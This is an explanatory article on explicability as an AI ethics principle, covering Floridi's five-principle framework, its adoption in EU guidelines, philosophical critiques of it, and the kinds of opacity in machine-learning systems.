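# Explicability as an AI ethics principle, and how the opacity of AI systems gave rise to explainable AI

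## The four principles of medical ethics and the fifth added for AI

Explicability is a principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It requires that people can understand how an AI system works and establish who is responsible for the way it works. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as an addition to the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice. An expert group advising the European Commission adopted it within weeks. The principle responds to opacity, which means that people cannot tell how or why a system reached an output. Explainable AI (XAI), a research field that builds methods for making AI systems and their outputs understandable, also responds to opacity. It is an open question how far these methods satisfy the principle.

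Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan because a program, using records of the applicant's income, occupation and past debts, gave her too low a score. The applicant may want to know what in the records lowered her score, and whether the employee, the bank or the company that sold the program is accountable for the refusal. Explicability requires an answer to both questions. The bank would meet only half of this requirement if it published its scoring formula but every party disclaimed the decision, or if a manager took full responsibility for a score that nobody could explain.

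### Trained models, black boxes and four similar words

The scoring program is a model, a rule that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the usual way of making one, which computer scientists call supervised learning. Engineers collect past cases, each of which pairs some inputs *x* (an applicant's debt history and occupation, say) with a known outcome *y* (the applicant repaid or defaulted). They choose a family *H* of candidate rules and a loss function *l*, which measures how far a rule's prediction *h(x)* lies from the true outcome. A computer then searches the family for the rule with the smallest average loss over the *n* past cases:

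$$\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Rules in the same family usually differ only in their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. A simple credit model might have ten, one weight for each fact about the applicant, and a loan officer could see from the list that missed payments count for more than years in the same job. A large neural network has billions of parameters. In both cases, the search chooses the values because they fit the past cases, and nobody has to give a reason why any one of them is right.

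A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden from them or beyond their understanding. For example, a bank employee may see an application go in and a score come out without knowing how the system produced the score. The workings may be a trade secret or too complex to understand, and these two causes require different remedies.

Writers use several words for what a black box lacks, and use them inconsistently. Transparency mostly means disclosure. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the telecoms company's research blog, cites a standard that defines it as making appropriate information about a system available to the relevant stakeholders. This information can include the system's limitations and design choices. But according to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a commentary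 from the intergovernmental economic organisation, transparency does not generally extend to source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and may also be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

Some authors treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing. Kirat and colleagues report that those who separate them tend to use "interpretability" to mean that people can follow how a model works in general. "Explainability" then means that someone can identify which properties of the input were responsible for a particular output and can answer "what-if" questions, such as whether a bank would have lent to the same applicant with a smaller debt. Lawyers mostly don't make these distinctions, and the common word in their literature is "explicability".

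Floridi's sense of explicability is broader than any of these because it includes accountability, a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The bank could disclose its model, choose one simple enough for anyone to follow, and explain every score, but it would still fall short of explicability if nobody had to answer for the refusals.

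### The four principles

The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four older principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beneficence requires doctors to act for the good of their patients. Non-maleficence requires them to avoid causing harm. Respect for autonomy means recognising patients' right to accept or refuse treatments. Justice requires a fair distribution of medical resources, for instance when a hospital can offer an experimental treatment to only some of the people who want it. The approach to medical ethics based on these four principles is called principlism.

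By 2018 governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had each issued their own principles for AI, and Floridi worried about a "market for principles" in which organisations could choose the ones that suited them. AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, began work in February 2018 with Floridi as its chair. Its scientific committee compared existing lists of principles instead of writing a new one from scratch. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) presented the result, and *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) gave a fuller account of the comparison.

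They picked six documents that were no more than three years old, dealt with AI's effect on society as a whole rather than on a single industry, and came from reputable organisations of at least national standing that brought together several kinds of stakeholder. The six documents gave them 47 principles. They took 18 of these from the Asilomar AI Principles, after setting aside five others on the conduct of research, but only three from the Partnership on AI's eight tenets. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, an earlier version of the analysis by Cowls and Floridi, covered five documents and 44 principles and left the Partnership out. It reached the same five headings, so the conclusion does not depend on including the Partnership.

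Floridi and colleagues then sorted the 47 principles under the four medical ones. They chose medicine as the model because they thought bioethics was the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, since both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. Most of the material fitted. Beneficence was the easiest to find, under names such as "well-being" and "the common good". Non-maleficence covered privacy, which was a principle in five of the six sets, as well as warnings about misuse and an AI arms race. Justice covered discrimination, shared prosperity and, in one European document only, the protection of social insurance and other systems of mutual help.

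Autonomy was explicit in only four of the six documents, and it needed some adapting for AI. In medicine, the usual threat to autonomy is that a patient lacks the mental capacity to decide, whereas people willingly give up decisions to AI. The five-principle framework therefore treats autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

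### What the four left over

The authors found that all six documents referred, in different words, to a need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone accountable for those decisions. These demands did not fit under any of the four principles.

| Document | Issuing body | Term, as the two papers report it |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute, with attendees of its Asilomar conference | Transparency |
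| Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI (2017) | University of Montreal | None given |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 (2017) | IEEE, a professional body for engineers | Transparency and accountability |
| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems (2018) | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | Accountability in Floridi and colleagues; transparency in Floridi and Cowls |
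| *AI in the UK* (2018) | House of Lords committee on AI | Intelligibility |
| Tenets (2018) | Partnership on AI | "Understandable and interpretable" |

The table supports the authors' conclusion only in part. Only the IEEE had terms for both intelligibility and accountability, the two parts of what became explicability. Neither paper quotes a term from the Montreal Declaration, although both count it among the documents that express the idea. The term quoted from the European ethics group changed from "accountability" to "transparency" between the two papers, without explanation. The comparison does show that concern about unintelligible and unaccountable systems was common in this literature. The authors proposed treating that concern as a single principle with two parts, but the documents cannot settle whether it is one.

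Floridi and colleagues base their argument on the analogy with medicine. In a hospital, it is clear who gives treatment and who receives it. The six documents were unclear about the equivalent roles for AI. In some, AI itself was to benefit people; in the Montreal Declaration, the development of AI was to promote justice; and the House of Lords committee hoped that citizens would flourish "alongside" AI. Floridi and colleagues ask whether people are the patient, the doctor, or both, and call this question the core justification for a fifth principle. They answer that it depends on who "we" are. A small fraction of humanity designs systems that are changing the lives of nearly everyone else, and the people affected need some way to understand what the designers are doing and hold them accountable for it.

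The authors think AI adds opacity to inequality of that kind, which is not new and which the principle of justice might seem to cover already. Each of the terms in the table, they write, captures "something seemingly novel about AI": its workings are often invisible or unintelligible to all but the most expert observers, and perhaps to them as well. This is why they regard explicability as specific to AI, while the other four principles carry over from medicine. Critics have since disputed whether explicability is a principle at all.

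### The two halves

Floridi and Cowls divide explicability into "epistemological" intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", and "ethical" accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

Kirat and colleagues distinguish three levels of explanation for how an algorithm works. A descriptive explanation traces every step from input to output, as a computer's log file does, and usually only a programmer can read it. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step, so engineers can verify that the program meets its specification. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate reasons for an output, which lie in both the data and the procedure. They give the example of an election, whose result depends on both the ballots and the rule for counting a majority. The refused applicant wants something like an argumentative explanation. Kirat and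 colleagues add that this kind becomes problematic when a system contains black boxes or changes its own procedure as it accumulates experience.

Intelligibility is harder still to achieve because different audiences need it. Floridi and Cowls require it both for experts, such as product designers and engineers, and for non-experts, such as patients and business customers. Floridi and colleagues went further and wanted society to negotiate its relationship with AI on grounds readily understandable to the person "on the street". A single explanation will rarely suit everyone. An engineer investigating why a credit model scores nurses too low needs the model's parameters and training data, which would be useless to a nurse. The principle therefore requires at least two kinds of understanding, and a method that provides one may not help with the other.

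Responsibility for the bank's refusal is also complicated. Kirat and colleagues break a credit decision into stages. The algorithm produces a score, which a computer scientist would already call a decision. The employee receives the score as a recommendation, then grants or refuses the credit. Liability generally attaches to this "final decision". Yet if the employee has no means of judging the score, they are answerable for a decision that was largely made before it reached them.

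*AI4People* makes separate recommendations for the two halves of explicability, intelligibility and accountability. For intelligibility, Floridi and colleagues propose a framework that would let individuals obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision, probably with different versions for different industries. For accountability, they propose court procedures for scrutinising algorithmic decisions, audits for unfair bias, an "AI ombudsperson" and a guided process for complaints. They expect the routes to redress to depend on the framework for explanations. Accountability also depends on intelligibility in their definition of the principle, since people need some understanding of why a bad outcome came about before they can hold anyone to account for it.

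### How explicability serves the other four

The authors describe explicability as "enabling the other principles", and later writers call it an enabling principle, meaning that its role is to make it possible to apply and satisfy other principles. The authors argue for this by going through the other four principles one by one.

Beneficence and non-maleficence require AI to do good and avoid harm, but people cannot check whether a system does either unless they understand what good or harm it is doing and how. A bank may believe that its model widens access to credit without realizing that the model has learned to turn away people from certain districts. Autonomy, in this framework, is the power to decide who decides. A bank's managers cannot sensibly choose between a loan officer and a model unless they know how the model would act in the officer's place. Justice requires that someone answer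 for a serious bad outcome, so people need to know whom to hold accountable and why the outcome happened.

The claim that the four principles depend on explicability is more convincing for some of them than for others. A bank can learn a good deal about harm without understanding how its model works, by comparing refusal rates and later defaults across groups of applicants. Autonomy and justice depend more on knowing the reasons for decisions. A person who delegates a decision wants to know how the system will behave in new cases, and a person who complains about a decision wants to know what went wrong in that case.

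The wording of the justice argument changed between the two papers. In 2018 the aim was to ensure that the people and organisations behind the technology are held accountable, which would require "some understanding" of the outcome. In 2019 the aim was to know whom to hold accountable, and the understanding had to be "adequate". Aiming only to know who is responsible makes the demand slightly weaker, since one can know this and be unable to act on it, but requiring "adequate" understanding makes it stronger. Floridi has kept to the 2019 definition since then, and when he republished the paper in 2021, explicability still consisted of intelligibility and accountability.

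### Uptake

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its first text, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), on 18 December, about three weeks after the AI4People paper. The draft adopted all five of that paper's principles, crediting Floridi's group and Beauchamp and Childress. The experts gave explicability the motto "Operate transparently". They asked that AI systems be open to audit and intelligible to people with varying levels of expertise, and that developers make their intentions known to those who deal with the system. They also treated explicability as a precondition of informed consent. In a footnote, they explained why they avoided the usual word, "explainability", and described explicability as covering "intelligibility" and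 "explainability", where Floridi's group had paired intelligibility with accountability. The draft still called for accountability measures, but its emphasis had shifted towards transparency.

The final guidelines came out in April 2019 with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They dropped beneficence, one of the principles that explicability had been added to enable. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, lists the inclusion of beneficence among the most controversial points the experts discussed.

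The experts, however, split explicability between two of the seven practical requirements they derived from the four principles. These are transparency (traceability, explainability and communication) and accountability (audits, the reporting of harm, trade-offs and redress). PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a page of guidance on AI, quotes the group's statement that the transparency requirement is "closely linked with the principle of explicability". In the final guidelines, the experts also concede that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output. For such black boxes they ask for other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, and they let the degree of explicability vary with the context and the harm that a wrong output could cause. On this reading, a bank might satisfy the principle even if it could not tell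 an applicant which facts led to the rejection.

Floridi and Cowls cite this adoption, and the guidelines' influence on an OECD recommendation that reached 42 countries, as signs of the framework's success. The adoption was not an independent test of the framework, because Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the Commission's expert group, and Cowls was AI4People's rapporteur. They disclose these roles in their paper.

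Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, and the researchers grouped explicability under it, along with explainability, interpretability and disclosure. They placed accountability under responsibility, which appeared in 60. The count therefore supports the view that both concerns are widespread, but gives no particular support to joining them in one principle. The documents also differed on what transparency requires. Some recommended that developers disclose source code, others that they disclose a system's limits, its possible impact or the investments behind it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups proposing audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

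Floridi and Cowls caution that the six documents in which they found agreement all came from initiatives with a global scope or from Western liberal democracies. They wanted perspectives from other regions, China in particular, before anyone applied the framework more broadly. Jobin and colleagues gathered a larger sample with a similar limitation. Of their 84 documents, 53 came from the United States, the United Kingdom, or the European Union and its other member states, and no African or South American country had a document of its own.

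*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a choice experiment to measure how much users value each of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. The 829 participants were in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, and the experiment covered medical, financial and educational settings. Across the whole sample, the top three principles were transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness, though preferences differed considerably by country and setting. The study defined explicability narrowly, as the absence of vagueness in an explanation, so the transparency ranking bears mainly on the intelligibility half of Floridi's principle. The accountability half seems to have mattered more to the largest group of participants, 47 percent, who showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, the family that contains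 accountability.

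## Whether explicability is a principle in its own right

Critics of the fifth principle mostly accept that people need to understand AI systems and know who answers for them, but deny that this need deserves its own principle. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a paper on evaluating health technologies, explains that the four older principles are prima facie in medical ethics, meaning that people must fulfil each one unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. If explicability has the same standing, the opacity of a bank's scoring program counts against using it even before anyone shows that the program harms applicants or treats them unfairly. Otherwise, someone must first say which of the other four principles the opacity puts at risk.

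### Deriving the duty to explain from the four

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), in *Explicability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, asked whether medicine needs explicability as an extra principle. They chose radiology because AI is further along there than in most specialties. US regulators had already cleared more than 80 radiology algorithms. In October 2020 they searched a medical research database for white papers by radiological associations and kept seven. All seven gave the opacity of AI systems as a reason for wanting something like explicability, but their other reasons varied. Canadian radiologists feared suspicion and a public backlash. A French group held that diagnoses need justification, and that physicians must not use an algorithm, even for a second opinion, if they cannot explain its result to the patient. None of the seven cited the five-principle framework.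 The French group adapted the Asilomar principles, and the European Society of Radiology adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics.

Ursin and colleagues argue that medicine needs a new principle only if it supports duties that the existing ones do not, and that the existing ones already support every duty to explain that radiologists recognise. Beneficence and non-maleficence support such a duty because a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis must examine how the system reached it, which keeps a person watching for the system's mistakes. The duty to avoid harm also gives doctors grounds to insist that manufacturers build explainable systems. Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, which patients cannot give without understanding the findings. Even a patient with an untreatable condition may want to know how doctors assessed it. Justice entitles patients to demand reasons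 when a hospital denies them care, and to have the same chance as other patients to get their questions answered.

Adding a principle would also have drawbacks. Beauchamp and Childress ground their four in common morality, the norms that people everywhere share, and a principle written for one technology weakens the claim that the list is universal. A longer list also gives each principle less weight and makes conflicts between principles harder to resolve. Other fields already have longer lists, with seven principles for public health, ten for global health nursing and sixteen for AI in nuclear medicine.

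How Floridi and his colleagues handled privacy gives some support to the view that explicability reduces to the other four principles. Privacy was also a common demand, but they placed it under non-maleficence rather than making it a separate principle. They made explicability separate because they thought it fitted under none of the four. If the duties to explain do fit, it would be more consistent to treat explicability as they treated privacy.

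However, the derivation relies heavily on medicine. A radiologist already owes her patients informed consent and professional care, while a bank employee owes a loan applicant neither. Outside medicine, explicability would have to be derived almost entirely from justice. Ursin and colleagues confine their conclusion to medicine, so it cannot settle whether explicability, which Floridi's group proposed for society as a whole, is a principle in its own right.

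The derivation also covers intelligibility better than accountability. Ursin and colleagues use "explicability" to mean making information understandable to patients, and most of the associations assume that the radiologist remains responsible for the diagnosis. The analysis therefore assumed an answer to the question "who is responsible for the way it works?" from the start. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* still holds that healthcare needs the fifth principle, and it connects inexplicability with device certification and liability as well as consent. How a hospital and a manufacturer should share liability is hard to derive from what a doctor owes a patient.

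Rejecting explicability as a separate principle need not weaken the demand for it. Ursin, Lindner, Ropinski and colleagues (2023) distinguished four levels of explicability that doctors need to obtain ethically defensible consent when they use diagnostic AI. The 2021 paper also grants that the word is useful, because it reminds doctors that communicating a finding takes more effort than disclosing it.

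### Is a conditional requirement a principle?

A more abstract version of the reduction does not depend on medicine. Its supporters define a principle as a general norm that guides conduct and supports narrower rules. They argue that people explain a model in order to avoid harm and act justly, which are ends in themselves. Explicability is therefore an epistemic requirement, meaning that it provides knowledge people need to fulfil a principle. They conclude that if the need for explicability always depends on some other principle, it is not a principle itself.

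Imagine an opaque program that times a city's traffic lights. It shortens journeys, harms nobody, treats every district alike and takes no choice away from anyone. If nothing is wrong with using it, opacity is not wrong in itself.

Suppose a hospital must choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate model that doctors can follow. By the same reasoning, the critics see a conflict between beneficence and whichever older principle made the explanation necessary, such as the patient's autonomy. They don't count explicability as a separate principle to be weighed against beneficence.

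Floridi made a similar argument about transparency in 2009, when he and Matteo Turilli wrote that it is not an ethical principle in itself but a "pro-ethical" condition that enables or impairs other principles. The later description of explicability as "enabling the other principles" is close to that view, so the critics can fairly ask why explicability should count as a principle when transparency did not.

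The traffic-light case shows that opacity can be harmless, but it does not help anyone recognise the harmless cases, because it stipulates the facts that opacity tends to hide. In a real city, somebody would have to find out whether the program treats every district alike. Comparing waiting times across districts might be enough, but the critics admit that it is often hard to rule out harm or bias without some explanation of the system.

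### One principle or three

In a 2020 comparison of twenty ethics codes on AI and big data, Michele Loi, Christoph Heitz and Markus Christen argued instead that the four principles need three additions rather than one, namely control, transparency and accountability.

The case for splitting explicability into transparency and accountability is that an organization can have one without the other. A bank might publish its scoring formula while nobody there takes responsibility for the refusals. Under a single principle, the bank would be rated half-compliant, and the rating wouldn't show which half was missing. The European Commission's experts listed transparency and accountability separately when they turned their four principles into practical requirements.

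Floridi keeps intelligibility and accountability together because people cannot hold anyone to account for an outcome they do not understand at all. Accountability does depend on intelligibility in this way, but they are still separate demands. Informed consent similarly depends on a patient's ability to understand what a doctor tells her, but consenting is not the same as understanding.

Control is a less convincing addition. In Floridi's framework, autonomy already includes the power to delegate decisions and to take them back, so a separate principle of control would have to require something more.

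If explicability is split into transparency and accountability, the argument that it can be reduced because it is an "epistemic requirement" applies only to transparency, which concerns what people know. A regulator might understand every line of the bank's program and still find that no employee, manager or supplier has to answer for it. Someone who wants to reduce accountability must therefore show that justice already requires it. If justice does, Loi, Heitz and Christen did not need to add it to the list.

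### Principles about other principles

Defenders of the fifth principle reply that the critics expect a principle to be more general than it needs to be. In an older version of principlism, the four principles fall between moral theories and practical decisions. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, and a Kantian, who judges them by duty, disagree about why a doctor should respect a patient's refusal, but both can accept that she should. The principle belongs on the list because rival theories support it and because it guides the doctor's decision. The defenders think explicability qualifies in the same way because, on all plausible moral theories, professionals must understand what they work with if they are to answer for the results.

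Principlism allows this reading. *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* notes that Beauchamp and Childress came to emphasise the grounding in common morality in later editions of their book. The number of principles is not fixed either. *Toward a Global Bioethics* points out that the World Medical Association's code of ethics adds respect for human life and for human dignity, which might be specifications of the original four principles or separate ones.

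The claim that all plausible theories agree needs qualification. They probably agree on a weaker claim, that professionals must know enough about a tool to judge when to rely on it, which may require much less than an explanation of each output. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and few people think this reckless when trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective.

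The defenders also have a precedent for a principle about other principles. DeMarco (2005), in *Principlism and moral dilemmas*, proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to the four: "Act to establish the mutual enhancement of all basic moral values." He uses an example from Beauchamp and Childress, in which a physician has promised to take her son to the library but an emergency requires her to stay at work. Some philosophers say that the emergency cancels the promise. Others say that the promise still binds, so she owes her son regret or compensation. DeMarco thinks both answers are incomplete because the same conflict will arise the next time she promises him an outing. He argues that she should stop making unconditional promises and arrange for someone else to take the boy when she cannot. Hospital managers may also have to organise cover, even though they face no dilemma themselves.

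The new principle is prima facie, like the other four, and equally abstract. DeMarco argues that it cannot be derived from them because it is about them. Defenders of explicability argue that explicability is similar, because it also sets conditions for fulfilling the other four, and so is about them, and makes the whole system work better.

But a norm can be about a principle and still follow from it. Anyone who has a duty not to cause harm also has a duty to take reasonable steps to find out whether she is causing it. This second duty is about non-maleficence and also follows from it. DeMarco has a better reason for thinking that mutuality is independent: none of the four principles requires anyone to prevent future conflicts between them. Autonomy by itself does not require a physician to protect beneficence, nor does beneficence by itself require her to protect autonomy. This reason does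 not extend to explicability, because each of the four principles seems to require people to seek the knowledge they need to satisfy it. *Compassionate Principlism* offers an alternative even to mutuality, proposing to settle conflicts by modifying beneficence instead of adding a fifth principle.

The reply therefore answers only part of the case for reduction. It shows that the critics were wrong to assume that a principle must sit at the highest level of generality. The critics also assume that a norm which always depends on others is not a principle, and the defenders respond mostly by using the word "principle" in a wider sense. They may do so, since principlists have never fixed its meaning, but the critics can accept this usage without changing their views about AI.

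### Decisions and the things that make them

Robbins objects to the principle on other grounds. According to *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019), the principle's purpose is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Someone has this control over an algorithm's output if she can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, and to do so she needs to know which considerations contributed to it. For example, a judge can reject a program's high-risk label if she learns that the defendant received it because of his race, but she can do very little if she learns only that his data resembled the data of other people with that label.

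The principle requires AI systems to be explicable, but Robbins argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision. He can reasonably demand a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but nothing is wrong if she suddenly starts dancing and says she doesn't know why. Requiring children to be "explicable" in everything they do would be absurd, and Robbins thinks it is equally mistaken to require this of AI. Limiting the requirement to decisions that significantly affect someone doesn't save the principle, because a rule about which decisions need explanations applies to whoever or whatever makes them and is no longer about AI.

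This is right about where the need for explanation comes from, and Floridi and colleagues partly concede the point by asking for explanations of "socially significant" decisions. But there is a practical reason to apply the requirement to the system too. A bank can ask a loan officer for her reasons after she has refused someone. If it uses a black box, it may have nobody to ask and nothing to consult. A bank that must explain its refusals therefore has to make sure, when it chooses a scoring program, that the program's decisions can be explained.

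The second part of the argument concerns low-risk uses. No one needs reasons for the moves of a program that plays the board game Go. Robbins extends the point to serious settings where the algorithm has a limited role. For example, banks use machine learning to flag suspicious card payments, which the customer then confirms or denies. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins says that if the program misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, so people should judge it on accuracy alone.

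The emergency-call example shows how hard it is to certify that a use is low-risk. Robbins mentions in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one, in which case the program could cause a death that an unaided operator would have prevented. A false alarm might also send an ambulance to the wrong patient. Better training for operators might solve these problems, so they don't prove that the program must explain itself. But they do show that someone has to study how people use a system to establish that it is harmless.

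### The catch

The third part of the argument is the most ambitious, because it would make explicable machine learning pointless wherever explanations matter. It runs as follows:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it are acceptable.
2. To check this, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If people already know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program, whose rules anyone can read.
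4. So for any decision that requires an explanation, machine learning is unnecessary.

Robbins illustrates this with an algorithm that decides on loans. Suppose the explanation for a refusal is that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The bank should reject that reasoning. Suppose instead that the explanation for an approval is that the applicant has low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. These are good reasons, but the bank already knew them and could have programmed them in directly.

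The argument is flawed because "know which considerations are acceptable" changes meaning between the second and third steps. Checking an explanation requires the ability to recognise a bad reason when one sees it, which is much easier than writing the program, which requires a complete list of good reasons in advance. A loan officer would reject height as a reason if she saw it in an explanation, though she had probably never thought of forbidding it.

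A list of good reasons is also not enough to write the program. The bank may know that debt, savings and rent all matter but not know how much each should count, or whether high debts matter less for someone with a secure job. Machine learning estimates those weights from past cases. A bank could use it to find the weights and still insist on approving every consideration the program uses.

The catch does hold for reasons that people can neither approve nor reject on sight. Robbins imagines a diagnostic program that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor would not know whether this was a discovery or a coincidence in the data, so the explanation could not justify the diagnosis and could only give researchers something to test. If the link proved real, doctors could add it to an ordinary program. Such cases matter because people often use machine learning to find patterns they have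 missed.

Someone who can recognise bad reasons can reject a decision after finding one, but to approve a decision they must be confident that the explanation hasn't left any bad reasons out. Robbins asks for all the relevant considerations and only those. The loan officer would accept an explanation that names three good reasons but omits a discriminatory one.

Robbins concludes that opaque machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, and that banks should go back to hand-written rules for refusing loans. This is stricter than the principle it is meant to replace, because Floridi's framework would permit a learned model if the bank could explain it.

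### When explanations have no ethical use

Six years later, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) turned from the principle to the methods. The paper covers explanations that a separate method produces for single outputs of an opaque model, and it classifies those outputs by whether people can verify them. Anyone can check whether a picture contains a cat, and a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. Players can judge a surprising move in chess or Go by whether it helps to win the game. But nobody can verify that a hiring program chose the best candidate, because even if she does well in the job, someone better may have been in the pool.

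Robbins sees some epistemic value in explanations because they can add to knowledge. A program that classifies moles by a feature no dermatologist had noticed would give cancer researchers a hypothesis, and a chess player could learn from the reasons for a move. For ethical purposes, people who can verify an output can control its use without an explanation. When they can't verify it, an explanation would help only if it were accurate, and Robbins thinks they have no way of telling. The model's patterns may have no equivalent in human language, and a reader can no more check an explanation of them than someone who knows no German can check a translation from it. Generating the explanation adds a second opaque process to the first, so it cannot assure anyone that a hiring model has avoided some combination of features that stands in for race. Robbins concludes that such explanations have no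 ethical value.

That conclusion is too strong as a claim about both positive and negative results. When the program reports that a mole is cancerous, doctors perform a biopsy. When it reports that a mole is harmless, they may well do nothing, and if the program is wrong, the patient may learn of the mistake only after the cancer has spread. People do not always verify the outputs they could verify, and the errors that go unchecked in this way are the most dangerous.

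Contrary to the translation analogy, an explanation can be tested without any knowledge of the model's inner patterns. If it gives an applicant's postcode as the reason for her rejection, the bank can change only the postcode and see whether the score moves. The test is imperfect, since features often affect the score in combination. Still, an explanation that exposes one discriminatory reason has ethical value for the applicant it affects, even if other explanations miss other reasons.

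The argument is aimed at a family of methods. If those methods cannot deliver the explanations that people are owed, the principle remains unmet, but that does not make it mistaken. Robbins accepts that explanations are essential in some contexts and recommends avoiding black boxes there.

### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Floridi's group never made clear whether their principle of explicability was an absolute requirement, a recommendation or something in between. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes to treat it as a prima facie duty, which can give way only for good reasons. The people who build, buy and regulate machine-learning systems would have a duty to make them explicable in morally significant situations. The paper concentrates on decisions that assess a person's abilities or character, as in sentencing, hiring and predictive policing.

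Cheon also disagrees with Robbins about who should receive the explanations. Robbins takes human control to be the whole purpose, and so directs them, in the 2019 paper, to the bank employee who uses the system. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income usually cannot tell whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Cheon replies that explicability has two purposes. Decision-makers need it for their autonomy, so that they can decide whether to follow a recommendation, and decision subjects need it so that their trust in the system is warranted. Their trust is warranted only if the system works reliably and the people behind it respond to their interests. The applicant may need expert help to evaluate an explanation, but without one she and her adviser would have nothing to evaluate. Robbins allows that explanations might serve her in other ways, for example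 by helping her to contest a mistake, so the disagreement is partly about whether the principle covers such uses.

According to Cheon, four considerations can override the duty: accuracy, as in medical diagnosis; urgency, as in emergency response; the privacy of people whose data an explanation would reveal; and fairness. Some of these are more persuasive than others. An emergency excuses a dispatcher from explaining a decision while the ambulance waits, but not from explaining it the next day. The worry about fairness is that simple, readable models may rely on proxies for race or gender. But people can at least see the proxy in a readable model, while a less readable one might contain the same proxy where nobody can find it. Unlike the other writers, Cheon adds that the legitimacy of a trade-off depends on whether the people the system affects accept or consent to it.

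Cheon's proposal to treat explicability as a prima facie duty is compatible with reducing it to other principles. Like the critics, Cheon describes explicability as instrumental to more fundamental values, and a derived duty can be prima facie just as a basic one can. The proposal changes the question from what explicability is to how much weight it has and what it should be weighed against.

The answers lead to different decisions in practice. Suppose the bank finds an opaque model that predicts defaults better than the one its employees can follow. If Robbins's 2019 argument is correct, the bank may not use the new model to refuse loans, however accurate it is. If explicability is a prima facie duty, the bank may use the model only after showing that the gain in accuracy justifies the loss of explanations, and perhaps only if applicants accept that trade. If explicability is derived from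 other principles, the bank must ask what the explanations were for. If it can guarantee fair treatment and a real chance of appeal in another way, it loses nothing of moral importance by giving up the explanations.

None of these positions makes it easy for the bank to weigh explicability against the model's benefits. If people need explanations to discover whether a model is harmful or unfair, then without explanations the bank's estimate of the model's benefits and harms is unreliable. The bank would first need other evidence, such as a comparison of refusals and defaults across groups.

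The dispute also affects who bears the burden of proof. If the need for explanation arises only when another principle is at stake, a rejected loan applicant may first have to show that the model treated her unfairly, which its opacity prevents her from doing. A standing duty to explain puts the burden on the bank. This is a practical reason to make explicability the default, even if its entire justification comes from the other four principles. *Responsibly trusting artificial intelligence in medical imaging diagnostics* (Brandt, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for hospitals. The people who work with AI should generally be able to trace how it reached its results, while hospitals evaluate for each process where this is necessary and helpful.

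## What makes an AI system opaque

A bank's scoring program may be opaque to a loan applicant because the bank keeps it secret, because she lacks the training to read it, or because nobody can explain why it produces its scores. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three forms of opacity, which have different remedies, and argued that people had been conflating them. The philosopher John Danaher calls them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

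### Secrecy

Many organisations deliberately hide how their systems work. Danaher gives two reasons. A company that has developed a valuable method loses its advantage if rivals can copy it, and people who know how a system classifies them can manipulate the data it uses. Google has both reasons to hide how it ranks search results, and a tax authority has the second reason to hide how its fraud-detection program works. The second reason is weaker in other cases. If a loan applicant learns that missed payments lower her credit score, the obvious way to improve it is to pay on time, which the bank wants anyway.

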